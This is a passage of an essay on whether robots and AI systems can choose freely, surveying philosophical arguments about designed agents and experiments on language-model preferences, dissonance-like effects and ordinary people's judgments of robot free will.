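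1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie doesn't act freely and isn't responsible for what he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, Ernie's zygote doesn't differ in any important way from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is responsible for anything.

Mele doesn't commit himself to the conclusion. The case matters for robots because Ernie, like a robot, had a designer with a purpose, yet he need not have any compelled values. He can reconsider his values whenever he likes, and Diana simply knows how that will turn out. If Ernie isn't free, it must be for some reason other than the one Hakli and Mäkelä give.

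In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion by small steps, using four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White because he expects to gain from it. He wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, so he satisfies Frankfurt's condition. He would also have acted differently if his reasons had been different, so he is moderately reasons-responsive. The cases differ only in what led him to reason so selfishly. The table adds a rough machine counterpart for each case.

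| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly | Rough counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists steer his reasoning from moment to moment | A robot whose operator adjusts its goals while it runs |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | A robot whose engineers wrote its goals into its code |
| 3 | His family and community trained him strictly when he was too young to resist | A language model that a company trained with examples and feedback |
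| 4 | Ordinary causes determined his character, and nobody manipulated him | A program with a goal that came out of training and that nobody intended |

Pereboom thinks Plum clearly isn't responsible in case 1. He finds no difference between any case and the next that would make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in case 4 either. He thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determine what Plum does in all four cases.

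The philosopher Michael McKenna replies by going through the cases in reverse. He argues that it isn't obvious that Plum lacks responsibility in case 4, where he came to be as he is in the way all of us may have. If no step between the cases makes a difference to his responsibility, it isn't obvious that he lacks it in case 1 either. Other compatibilists look for a difference between the cases. Fischer and Ravizza's condition of ownership might provide one, since Plum never took responsibility for a process that neuroscientists steer from outside. The condition helps much less with case 2, where Plum has used the same deliberation all his life.

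Fischer thinks that Ernie can be responsible, and this seems the better answer, because Diana's plans are a fact about her and not about Ernie. If lightning had happened to arrange the same atoms in the same way, he would have had exactly the same thoughts and faced the same choices. Diana may well share the blame for what he does, but that doesn't remove his share.

These two arguments don't show that robots in particular aren't free, even if one disagrees about Ernie. Both are about determinism, so if they work, they count equally against the freedom of a competent adult in a deterministic world.

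### Design as covert manipulation

In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) tries to show that designers deprive machines of something that people have. He begins with companies, which we regularly blame even though they aren't conscious. He thinks responsibility requires control, intention and knowledge of harm. A well-organised company can have all three, and an intelligent machine appears to have them too.

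However, Courtenage argues that the machine lacks control, and he distinguishes two ways to interfere with a choice to explain why. Suppose X wants Z to suffer and will secretly step in if Y tries to leave Z alone. Like Jones, Y can still be responsible for what he does. But if X instead secretly alters Y's beliefs and desires so that Y can't conceive of any plan except harming Z, Y isn't responsible, although he does exactly what he wants. The libertarian Robert Kane calls this second kind of interference covert nonconstraining control.

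Courtenage thinks a designed machine is like a victim of hidden manipulation. People build a machine to achieve a goal, and they can be confident it will do so only if its design determines what it wants and how it chooses. The machine, like the victim, is unaware of this influence, so it always has an excuse for what it does.

He considers whether a machine could escape by making some of its decisions at random. A person who rolls a die and acts on the result is responsible because she decided to rely on the die, whereas a machine's designers made that decision for it.

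Companies are also designed, through their charters and policies, but Courtenage still considers them responsible. Their members have wills that the founders didn't design, and a board can rewrite the charter. Hakli and Mäkelä, by contrast, think a company's dependence on its members undermines its responsibility, because the members give it its purpose and decision-making procedures. Since two careful arguments from outside control lead to opposite conclusions about companies, that idea of control probably isn't precise enough to settle whether machines can be responsible.

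Courtenage also points out that an observer can't detect covert manipulation, so List's approach of asking how best to explain what a system does could never take it into account. Ann and Beth would indeed look the same, but a machine's history is often much easier to find out than a person's, because companies keep records of how they trained it. A court that accepted a historical condition would have evidence to examine.

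Near the end of the paper, Courtenage concedes that a robot's design might influence it so weakly that it would be free enough to be responsible. His example is a robot whose only instructions are to make people happy by being happy itself, and to learn from happy people how to do this. He doesn't know where to draw the line between a strong design and a weak one. Still, the concession weakens his conclusion a good deal, because his objection then applies only to machines that their designers control tightly, rather than to all machines.

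### Genes and parents

The obvious reply to all these arguments is that people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate this and accept that outside causes may determine people's characters too, but they say that only a particular kind of determination undermines autonomy. They therefore need to explain what is special about the kind that affects robots.

Hakli and Mäkelä follow Mele in allowing that a value can be compelled even when no agent is behind it, so a designer's intention can't be what makes a robot's values compelled. This is sensible, because otherwise a robot would become more autonomous whenever its engineers gave it a goal by mistake.

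Even if robots can't shed the goals they start with, people can't shed all of theirs either. Hardly anyone could stop minding pain, and many parents could not stop caring about their children if they tried. Yet we don't usually think that a mother who runs into a burning house for her son has failed to act autonomously. Having a single value that it can't shed therefore seems compatible with an agent having a great deal of autonomy, provided the agent can weigh that value against other things.

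A more promising difference is how much of an agent's outlook comes from one source, and whether she ever gets a chance to question it. The mercenary's father had enormous influence over him, but he didn't choose the son's temperament or the people the son met later. A robot's designer may control nearly all of this. If that is the important difference, though, it is one of degree, and there will be people on the wrong side of some machines. A language model has learned from the writing of millions of people who disagree about almost everything, whereas a child in a closed religious sect may hear only one view until she grows up. (The company that trained the model may have narrowed its outlook again afterwards, and the child may eventually leave.)

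### Gudmunsen's answer

The British philosopher Zacharus Gudmunsen has replied to Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. He starts from what philosophers call design cases, such as Ernie's. He argues that each of the main replies to these cases allows engineers to build a responsible agent, though some replies restrict the engineers' methods much more tightly than others.

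Someone who holds that Ernie is as responsible as anybody else can say the same of a robot with the right capacities, so engineers need only build those capacities. Someone who accepts Fischer and Ravizza's condition of ownership will want the robot to form its view of itself from experience, so the engineers must leave it time and freedom to do so. On Mele's account, they must avoid giving it values it can't shed. A libertarian will also want some of its choices to be undetermined in the right way, which is hard to arrange because libertarians disagree about what the right way is, even in people. Free-will sceptics such as Pereboom deny that anyone deserves blame, so they would deny that the robot does.

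In his doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) is less optimistic. He argues that designed systems generally aren't autonomous, although some special kinds of design might produce one that is. He sees a conflict between a moral agent's need to respond well to moral reasons and its need for those responses to be its own. A machine that reliably gives the right moral answer may do so only because it defers to people, much as a student can get full marks by copying.

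Gudmunsen's solution is to let artificial agents evolve. In artificial life research, programmers set up a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves with variations and compete, and the ones that cope best leave the most copies. Gudmunsen hopes that such programs could develop values nobody gave them. He doesn't think they need to be conscious. He wants them partly because he thinks an agent with its own moral nature could help people notice biases that all humans share.

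Evolution weakens the designer's control, but how much depends on what she does. If she chooses the simulated world, runs it ten thousand times and keeps only the programs that behave as she likes, she does something similar to what Diana did, using trial and error instead of perfect foresight. If she runs one world once and accepts whatever comes out, her position is more like a parent's. Agents produced this second way would have a better claim to values of their own, but people would have much less reason to expect those values to be good.

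### Learning and self-revision

Most current AI systems learn from data, and programmers do not write the systems' values line by line. Hakli and Mäkelä think this makes no difference, even when the designers can't predict what a robot will learn, because some goal has to guide the learning and engineers supply it.

The argument that engineers choose a robot's goals by choosing its reward function is too quick, because the robot may not want what the function rewards. A reward function is a rule for changing a network during training. It need not be a goal that the finished network has, and engineers often stop using it once training is over. Similarly, evolution favoured genes that people passed on, but many people don't want children and use contraception without feeling that they have failed.

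A robot may end up with goals that surprise its designers as much as anyone. This doesn't make the robot autonomous, because it may be unable to give up those goals, but it does count against Courtenage's claim that a machine's will is entirely bound by its design.

Courtenage argues that a machine could not become autonomous later by revising its own values, because it would judge its design by standards that came from the same design. This is Strawson's regress again, and it applies to the mercenary too. The son used something he already had, perhaps a capacity for pity, to reject what his father had taught him. If a person can become autonomous by revising his values in this way, a robot should be able to as well.

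Mele's condition is much easier to meet than Strawson's. It requires only that an agent's present values aren't compelled, not that the agent chose all of them. An agent that could examine any of its goals in light of the others, and retrain itself to drop those that didn't fit, would meet the condition for each goal in turn, even though it could never drop them all at once. But the agent would have to be actually able to do this. If one goal always led it to protect that goal from revision, permission to retrain itself would make little difference.

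A simple test would be to give an agent good evidence that its main goal does harm by the agent's own standards, along with the means to change that goal, and see whether the agent changes it. Voyager would fail because it can't drop its general aim. Most adults could pass for many of their aims, though often slowly and after a struggle, as the mercenary did.

### Farnsworth's self-maintaining whole

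In *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, the biologist Farnsworth (2017) argues that an agent must have a definite self before we can ask whether it determines what it does. This requirement is more basic than having the right values or the right history, and he thinks present-day robots don't meet it.

Farnsworth requires an agent to be what he calls a Kantian whole, after a definition by Immanuel Kant. This is a system in which every part depends on the whole to exist, and the whole exists only because of its parts. His main example is a bacterium, which makes the proteins and membranes that keep it alive. It takes in food and energy from outside, but uses its own organisation to turn them into more of itself.

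He makes this precise with the idea of an autocatalytic set from chemistry. A catalyst is a molecule that speeds up a reaction without being used up. A set of reactions is autocatalytic if some molecule in the system catalyses every reaction, and if the reactions can build all the system's molecules from raw materials in the environment. Suppose the environment supplies molecules *a* and *b*:

- *a* + *b* → *c*, with *d* as the catalyst
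- *b* + *b* → *d*, with *c* as the catalyst

Each reaction makes the catalyst for the other. Once started, the pair sustains itself as long as *a* and *b* last. If you remove either reaction, the other nearly stops.

A Mars rover works alone on another planet, but Farnsworth doesn't think it is a Kantian whole, because people gathered the materials, put them together and programmed its goal. He regards the rover as an extension of its makers, like a very sophisticated hammer. The rover and its design team together might qualify as a Kantian whole.

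Farnsworth's other requirements are mostly computational. The agent needs a model of itself in its surroundings. It uses the model to list possible responses, predicts the future each would lead to, and picks the best according to a goal that comes from within. This is close to McCarthy's account of greedy John, with a model of the self added. "Deep" free will requires at least two levels of goals, with the higher one governing the lower. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has one level, because evolution fixed how much sugar it looks for and how long it tumbles before trying a new direction. If it could adjust these settings according to a plan of its own, it would have two. He thinks that most vertebrates probably have two or more levels and that humans have the most.

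He accepts that computers could meet these computational requirements without much trouble. He also accepts that no agent, including a human, chooses its highest goal, which must come from natural selection, chance or a designer.

That admission makes it hard to see why being a self-maintaining whole should matter so much. If evolution gave us our highest goal and we can still be free, then getting its goal from outside can't be what disqualifies the rover. Farnsworth can answer that an organism builds itself around its goal, whereas people put the rover's goal into a finished machine. But Ernie also built himself. Diana only assembled the zygote, which then grew like any other, so Ernie is as much a Kantian whole as anybody. Farnsworth's condition therefore doesn't address the worry about designers, because someone could meet it and still have a character that another person planned in every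 detail.

It also gives odd results when a person can no longer maintain herself. A patient whose heart, lungs and kidneys have failed may depend entirely on machines that engineers built and nurses run. She can still decide whether to continue treatment, and her doctors will respect her decision because they take it to be hers.

Self-maintenance might matter for a different reason. A bacterium dies if it does the wrong thing too often, so things can go well or badly for the bacterium itself, whereas when a rover breaks down, the loss seems to fall entirely on the people who sent it. This may help to explain why a goal can matter *to* an organism, but it bears more on whether machines have interests than on whether they can choose. Farnsworth does not rule out a synthetic robot that builds and maintains itself, and such a robot would have free will by his definition if it also had the right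 kind of goals.

### Is free will specific to humans?

The Italian philosopher Calì argues in *Free will and algorithms* that one kind of free will, if it exists, belongs to humans alone. This is "ambitious" free will, or agent causation, which is the power to start a new chain of causes. Calì calls it an "androrithm", a human trait that nobody can turn into an algorithm. He grants that machines could probably have the freedom compatibilists describe. They could certainly have a freedom that consists of chance, as in navigation systems that occasionally try a random road.

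Some of the contrasts Calì draws don't depend on agent causation and are easier to check. He thinks people can choose to do nothing, whereas a machine that doesn't choose has crashed. But programmers can include doing nothing among a program's options, as Klyubin and his colleagues did for their maze agent. Calì also asks whether a chess computer could play a bad move on purpose, as a tired champion might to let a promising young player win. It could if someone reversed its preference, and so could the tic-tac-toe program that searches. A language-model agent might do so unprompted if it had the broader aim of encouraging beginners. Calì could object that this aim would come from a designer, but that objection returns to the argument about manipulation and doesn't identify an ability that machines lack.

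Calì's main reason is that nobody knows what freedom is, so engineers don't know what to reproduce. He quotes the computer scientist Luca Gambardella, who told him, "Tell me what something looks like and I will reproduce it for you." But people often produce things they don't understand. Bakers made bread rise for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, and parents have children without a theory of free will. Calì allows at one point that engineers could reproduce freedom in a sophisticated AI if we came to understand it.

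He then gives a different reason, that ambitious freedom emerges from the processes of a whole living organism and so is more than any set of functions. If that is correct, it may rule out computers, but it doesn't explain why only humans should have freedom, because a dog is a whole living organism too.

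## Experiments on choice in language models

According to a long tradition in psychology, people who freely agree to argue for a view they reject come to accept it a little, whereas people who are ordered to argue for it do not. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), including the Harvard psychologist Mahzarin Banaji, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o shows the same difference. They had it write essays for or against the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and then rate him. Its ratings moved towards the position it had argued, and they moved further when the prompt said it was free to choose which essay to write.

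### Cognitive dissonance

The American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in the 1950s that conflicting thoughts cause discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, and that people change their minds to get rid of it. Suppose a student who opposes a tax writes an essay in favour of it because a researcher asked her to. She can't undo the essay or tell herself that she had no choice, so the easiest way to remove the conflict is to dislike the tax a bit less. If the researcher had ordered her to write it, the order would explain the essay and she would have no conflict to remove.

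Psychologists call this design induced compliance. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance* recounts that Festinger's successors came to regard choice as a necessary condition for the effect, partly because it distinguished dissonance from other explanations. The best-known of these is Daryl Bem's theory that people work out their own attitudes by treating their actions as evidence, much as an observer would. This process doesn't require any discomfort.

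### The Putin essays

Lehr and colleagues ran two studies. The first used 150 conversations, all of which offered GPT-4o a choice. The second used 900 and went as follows:

1. A prompt asked for a positive essay about Putin, a negative one, or a control essay about the normal distribution, the bell curve used in statistics.
2. In half of the conversations, the prompt said GPT-4o could "freely choose" between the positive and negative essays, but that the researchers already had plenty of one kind and would find the other more useful. In the other half, the prompt simply demanded one kind.
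3. After the essay, a new prompt announced an unrelated task and told GPT-4o to ignore what it had just written and answer from its broad knowledge of Putin and the world.
4. GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic effectiveness and his vision, each on a seven-point scale.

The table shows the second study's effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

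| Ratings compared | Essay demanded | Choice offered |
|---|---|---|
| After a positive essay and after a control essay | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| After a negative essay and after a control essay | 1.37 | 1.83 |
| After a positive essay and after a negative essay | 3.23 | 4.18 |

Lehr and colleagues point out that effects this large do not occur in research on people. The effects are probably this large partly because 150 conversations with one model vary much less than 150 people do, which increases *d*.

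The effect of choice was smaller and uneven. Offering a choice made ratings after a positive essay clearly more positive (*d* = 0.98), but ratings after a negative essay only slightly more negative (*d* = 0.25). The latter difference was not quite significant in the numerical ratings alone. Lehr and colleagues explain the imbalance by noting that offering a choice slightly raised all ratings of Putin. When they adjusted for this, choice strengthened the effect of both kinds of essay.

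The effect of choice hardly changed when the researchers took into account how good and how positive the essays were. They had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin on both measures, to test whether GPT-4o had simply written better essays when the prompt offered a choice and been influenced more by them.

Lehr and colleagues had predicted that the offer would make no difference, since a language model presumably has no sense of itself as an agent. They concluded that GPT-4o has "some functional analog" of a human self. They also said that their results don't indicate consciousness or free will, and most likely arise because the model mimics human characteristics.

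### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

A language model produces each word based on the text before it, so an essay praising Putin could make later text about him more favourable whether or not anything like a self is involved. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, tested this by repeating the first study three times, but with GPT-4o writing the essay in some conversations and the user supplying it in others. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay in both cases. Somebody else's essay may also persuade a person who reads it, but she has no dissonance to resolve because she didn't write it.

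This is a good explanation of the basic effect, and Lehr and colleagues had largely anticipated it. They thought the preceding text might account for the shifts in the conversations without a choice, where people are not supposed to change their attitudes much. But it doesn't explain why offering a choice made the shifts bigger, and Cummins and colleagues did not repeat that comparison. They answered more generally that small changes in a prompt often have large effects on a model's output, and that nobody thinks each of these effects requires a self. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues rejected the charge that they had treated the model as a person, and maintained that new data invalidated their critics' evidence.

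The two kinds of prompt also differed in more than how much freedom they offered. One was polite, mentioned both essays and gave a reason for preferring one of them, while the other was a blunt demand. Any of these differences could have influenced the ratings.

A better experiment would vary both the essay's author and the offer of choice. The user could supply the essay and mention that she was free to choose which kind to write. If this increases the shift in GPT-4o's ratings as much as offering the choice to GPT-4o does, then the words about freedom cause the increase, regardless of whose freedom they describe. If the increase occurs only when GPT-4o both makes the choice and writes the essay, the case for something like a self would be much stronger.

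Even then, the experiment would test how GPT-4o reacts to being *told* that it has a choice. In the first study, GPT-4o rarely refused to write the requested essay, and when it did, the researchers discarded the conversation and ran it again. The design therefore excludes refusal, the clearest way to exercise freedom of choice. Experiments on people have a similar limitation, because the researchers need nearly everyone to agree and so offer what Lehr and colleagues themselves call an illusion of choice.

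### The human effect may not exist

It is not clear that people behave as GPT-4o did. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers et al., 2024) reports the largest test so far, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Most participants were students who opposed higher tuition fees. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, the experimenters told some of them to write an essay in favour of an increase and let others choose whether to write one. A control group wrote about something else. Those who argued for higher fees ended up less opposed to them than the control group, but those given a choice changed no more than those told to write the essay.

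The 1983 experiment that this one was modeled on had ten people in each group. With groups that small, chance can easily create a false difference or hide a real one.

Some psychologists dispute the failed replication, including Eddie Harmon-Jones, who also worked on the GPT-4o study. He and a colleague objected that students who had no choice still reported a moderate amount of freedom, so perhaps both groups felt dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that nine earlier studies recorded even more perceived freedom in the group without a choice, yet were still counted as support for the theory. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data and found that students who *felt* freer when writing in favour of higher fees changed their attitudes more. Sleegers and colleagues point out that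 this is only a correlation. Students with strong opinions may both feel less free to argue the other side and be harder to persuade.

If the replication is right, GPT-4o behaves more like the people described in psychology textbooks than like actual people. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the model absorbed the tendency towards consistency from human language. But if people don't reliably respond to choice in this way, the model more likely learned the pattern from the many texts that describe the effect as a fact. The prompt even used an instruction typical of experiments on the effect. This isn't proof, because the tasks differed and the human result could still turn out to be wrong. A useful way to distinguish the two explanations would be to look for cases where what people do differs from what they write about it.

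### Simulated participants

Google's Gemma 2 model did not show the effect without help. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used it to generate the actions of simulated people in three classic experiments. In one, a participant does a tedious task and then accepts money to tell the next person it was fun. When the model generated actions directly from each character's memories and situation, no attitudes changed in any of the experiments.

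Attitudes did change when the researchers made the model go through the steps of a psychological theory first. In the version based on Festinger's theory, the model summarised the situation, listed the character's relevant attitudes and beliefs, and looked for a conflict among them. If it found a serious one, it noted that the character felt discomfort, proposed three ways to resolve the conflict and picked the most plausible. A second version counted only conflicts that threatened the character's view of herself as moral or competent. A third, based on Bem's theory, used three questions about the character herself and did not look for conflict.

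All three versions reproduced the classic results. The same behaviour can therefore come from different processes, one of which involves no dissonance. A change in GPT-4o's ratings doesn't show which of these processes, if any, caused it. Matyas and colleagues also had to adjust the simulations by hand to make them work. At first every character waited in a café before going to the laboratory, but this clashed with some characters' personalities and created conflicts unrelated to the experiment.

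### Sticking to an earlier answer

Consistency is easier to study when a question has a right answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. They then gave advice supposedly from another model, stated that model's accuracy, and asked for a final answer. In half of the trials the models could see their first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx". People can't be tested this way because they remember what they said.

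Gemma 3 changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden but only 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Seeing the answer also made the model more confident in it, although it gave the model no new information about the city it was asked about. People similarly tend to favour an option because they picked it.

The model might instead be copying whatever answer it is shown. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by asking which of two numbers is even, a question the model always got right. When they secretly replaced its correct answer with the wrong one, the model abandoned the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they displayed its real answer, so it wasn't copying blindly. To find out whether the model favours an answer because the answer is its own, researchers have to show it the same answer attributed to someone else. If it keeps that answer just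 as often, its preference isn't due to having chosen the answer.

Gemma 3 also gave too much weight to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence about two and a half times as much as it should have. When its initial confidence was below about 77%, it changed its answer more often than not, even if the prompt described the source of the opposing advice as 50% accurate, which is no better than chance.

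This result is a problem for the more ambitious claim in Porter's *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) that language models can show a compatibilist form of free will by revising their answers to moral dilemmas. Porter set the temperature to zero, so that the models would work deterministically, then introduced personal relationships or social pressure and asked them to reconsider. Porter treats a revised judgement as a sign of reasons-responsiveness and one that never changes as evidence against it. But an agent that gives in to a coin toss also revises its judgement, and Fischer and Ravizza's condition requires a sensible pattern, in which good reasons, and not bad ones, change the agent's mind. A fair test therefore has to include bad reasons and count giving in to them as a failure.

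Porter also describes models as "experiencing psychological discomfort" when they notice an inconsistency, but no answer to a dilemma could establish that. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) uses looser signs of dissonance, such as hedging, excessive justification or a sudden change of position after contradictory prompts. Training a model to be cautious could produce the hedging and excessive justification, and confusion could cause the change of position.

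### Fitting a utility function

A chooser normally has preferences that exist before anyone asks about them. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested this by showing models many pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving an endangered species, and asking which they preferred. They then looked for a set of numbers, or utilities, that would reproduce the answers. In their method each outcome *x* has an average utility μ*ₓ* and a variance σ*ₓ*², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

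P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time.

Such numbers would not fit random answers well, because random answers would often be circular, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models' answers fitted better, and the largest gave circular answers less than 1% of the time. Some of the fitted values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

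These experiments test consistency, and the results rule out the view that a large model's answers to such questions are just noise. They are weaker evidence that the preferences belong to the model. People's writing already contains a fairly coherent ranking of outcomes, with a cure for a disease well above a broken window, so a program that only predicted a typical writer's answers would also be consistent, and would become more so as its predictions improved. The exchange rate for lives is harder to explain this way, since hardly anyone recommends it in writing, but it could be a side effect of how often and in what tone the training text mentions different countries.

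### Order and wording

Other experiments suggest that many of these preferences are fragile. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* reports more than 5,000 choices by GPT-4, an older model, in which the order and labels of the two options were random. GPT-4 picked the first option 63% of the time, whereas an unbiased chooser would pick it half the time. It also preferred the option labelled B to the one labelled C 74% of the time, possibly because B is more common than C in text. When the labels were the symbols % and *, it picked the more popular label 54% of the time.

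Mazeika and colleagues dealt with the effect of option order by asking about each pair in both orders and combining the answers. A model that always picks the first option is then reasonably scored as indifferent. But this method doesn't address the effects of wording. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell examined studies that use surveys to find out which culture's values a model shares. They found that the results varied greatly with question format, that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict its agreement on others, and that instructions to adopt a culture's perspective had erratic effects.

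People's answers also depend on wording, and many of Johansson and Hall's participants defended a face they had not picked, so an agent can have preferences and still choose somewhat inconsistently. The important comparison is between the strength of the preference and the effect of changes in presentation. Labels hardly matter if a model picks charity over vandalism in every order, format and language. But if its choice between two jobs reverses when option B is relabelled C, it probably had no preference between them.

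### Choices with a cost

Economists trust a preference more when someone gives something up for it. Keeling, Street and colleagues applied this test to language models in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024). They told models to win as many points as possible in a simple game, but added that the highest-scoring option came with pain. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among others, mostly chose points when the pain was mild and switched to avoiding it above some threshold. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided it at any intensity.

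The trade-off looks human, but both the pain and the points existed only in the prompt. A novelist doesn't need to feel a burn to work out when a character would give up a prize to avoid one, and a model could do the same from what it has read. A more telling experiment would disrupt the model's actual work, such as by removing tools it needs for a task it otherwise pursues persistently.

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Tagliabue and Dung first asked models which topics they preferred, then let them move around a virtual environment and choose what to engage with, and finally attached costs and rewards to the options. The models' behavior correlated reliably with their stated preferences, though more strongly in some models and conditions than in others. But their answers to a questionnaire about matters such as autonomy and purpose in life were not consistent across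 versions that meant the same thing.

This is the closest counterpart to Maoz's comparison of people's gifts to charity with their earlier ratings. Agreement between words and actions is evidence against the idea that a model produces stock phrases about its likes with no connection to its behaviour. The model could still be giving a consistent performance, since a model playing a curious assistant would both say it likes philosophy and go to where the philosophy is. One could test for this by giving the model different characters to play and checking which preferences remain. If a preference disappears with the character, it belongs to the role. It is more plausibly the model's own if it persists across many roles, even when the model has to give up something significant to act on it.

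### Tests by developers

Developers have access to their models before release and can run such tests on a large scale. Anthropic reported one in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), which describes the model's abilities and risks. The company had the model repeatedly choose between two tasks and ranked the tasks by its choices. Claude consistently avoided harmful tasks. When it was also allowed to do no task, it preferred most ordinary tasks to opting out. In simulated conversations that it could end, it tended to do so when users were abusive or kept asking for harmful material.

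The opt-out improves on the Putin study because here a refusal counts as a result rather than a failed trial. However, Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests, so its aversion to them is unsurprising. Preferences the company did not aim for, such as one between two equally harmless subjects, would be better evidence that the model has tastes beyond its instructions. Independent researchers should also repeat such tests, since a company has an interest in presenting its product favorably.

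### What would separate preference from imitation?

The most direct test of imitation would be to train two small models, one on ordinary text and one on the same text without descriptions of dissonance experiments, and offer both a choice of essays. If only the first responded to having a choice, it would have learned the effect from those descriptions. If neither did, the result would be hard to interpret, because small models may lack the ability altogether.

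For preferences, the better test is to intervene inside the model. If researchers find internal activity that seems to represent how good an option is, they could increase it for one task and see whether this changes the model's statements about the task, how often it picks the task, and how much it gives up to get it. If only the statements change, the model has learned how people talk about preferences. If all three change, and still do with unfamiliar tasks and reworded questions, then something in the model makes the difference to what it does, as List's third condition requires.

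That result would not show whether the model had acquired the preference by imitating people, but it wouldn't need to. A man may like opera only because his parents did, but he still likes it and will pay for a ticket.

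## How ordinary people judge whether robots choose freely

An experiment can show that a language model has a stable preference, but it can't settle whether acting on that preference counts as choosing freely. List answers this question with three conditions for free will, which he defends partly by saying that they capture what people ordinarily mean by the term. Researchers can test that claim by describing different agents to people and asking which ones they consider free.

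### Souls and the capacity to choose

Some philosophers and scientists have assumed that ordinary people tie free will to the soul. If so, most people would deny that robots have free will, however cleverly the robots behaved. In 2014 the psychologists Monroe, Dillon and Malle tested this in *Bringing free will down to Earth*. They described several agents, including a human, a cyborg and a robot, and examined whether people's judgments of free will and blame depended on whether the agent had a soul or on its capacity for choice. Varying the agent helps because anyone who believes in souls will think a normal human has both, so asking only about humans wouldn't show which one matters.

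According to Brown University (2014), where Malle worked, people ascribed free will to an agent when they thought it could make an intentional and independent choice, even if they believed in souls. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) later used this result to explain why changing people's general belief in free will has little or no effect on their moral judgments. They suggest that people judging a wrongdoer consider whether that particular agent could choose, rather than consulting a theory of free will.

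Most people therefore don't seem to think a robot needs a soul to choose freely. The result doesn't show what would convince them that a robot can choose.

### Robots with and without feelings

The philosopher Joshua Shepherd asked people to imagine robots that look, talk and act just like humans. One of them, Sal, finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. People tended to judge Sal free and responsible for what he did when Shepherd described the robots as conscious, and tended not to when he described them as not conscious. But Shepherd's conscious robots felt pain, had emotions, saw colours and consciously deliberated, so it isn't clear which of these abilities affected people's judgments.

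Nahmias, Allen and Loveall (2020), in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, studied how people judge whether robots choose freely, using undergraduates at Georgia State University with an average age of about 20. In the first study, 324 students read about either humans or humanoid robots doing ordinary things. One character yells when a car door slams on its hand, another frees a dog's trapped paw, and a third hesitates between two brands of cereal. The students then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Eight statements concerned free will, including whether the robots can make choices, could do otherwise and are in control of their actions. Others concerned responsibility, emotions, sensations and reasoning.

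The students credited the robots with much less free will than the humans, although both behaved in exactly the same way. The difference was about one and a half times the typical spread of ratings within a group. The robots' average rating was close to the middle of the scale, so the students seem to have been unsure whether the robots had free will rather than convinced that they lacked it.

Some students read that the robots learned from experience, and others that programmers had supplied everything the robots needed to know. This made no detectable difference to any of the ratings. That is surprising if ordinary people share Hakli and Mäkelä's concern with where an agent's values come from, though the stories were about learning languages and adapting to situations, not acquiring values. Nahmias and colleagues also suspect that people think of all robots as fully programmed, and that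 a few sentences can't change this.

In the second study, 278 students read about robots that behave just like people. In one version the robots really feel pain, see colours and experience emotions, and in the other they only appear to. The table shows which ratings differed between the two versions.

| What students rated | Higher for robots described as conscious? |
|---|---|
| Free will | Yes, but only just (*p* = 0.05) |
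| Moral responsibility | No |
| Basic emotions, such as fear and sadness | Yes |
| Social emotions, such as guilt and pride | Yes |
| Sensations | Yes |
| Reasoning and reflection | No |
| Understanding of minds | No |

The description had a small effect on ratings of free will, about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. When Nahmias and colleagues controlled for how much emotion each student ascribed to the robots, the effect almost disappeared. Ratings of sensation, such as whether the robots really heard music, did not predict ratings of free will in the same way.

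They conclude that people connect free will with consciousness because nothing can matter to an agent without feelings. On this view, a robot that can't be disappointed or ashamed doesn't care which option it takes, even if it compares them carefully. Like the Tehran philosophers who replied to List, they draw on Peter Strawson's account of responsibility.

The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak, though the explanation is attractive. The same description gave the robots both emotions and sensations, so the only way to separate them was to compare answers within one questionnaire. A student who is generally impressed by robots may rate them highly on both guilt and free will without basing one rating on the other. A better test would describe some robots with emotions but no sensations and others with the reverse.

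### Did the car act freely?

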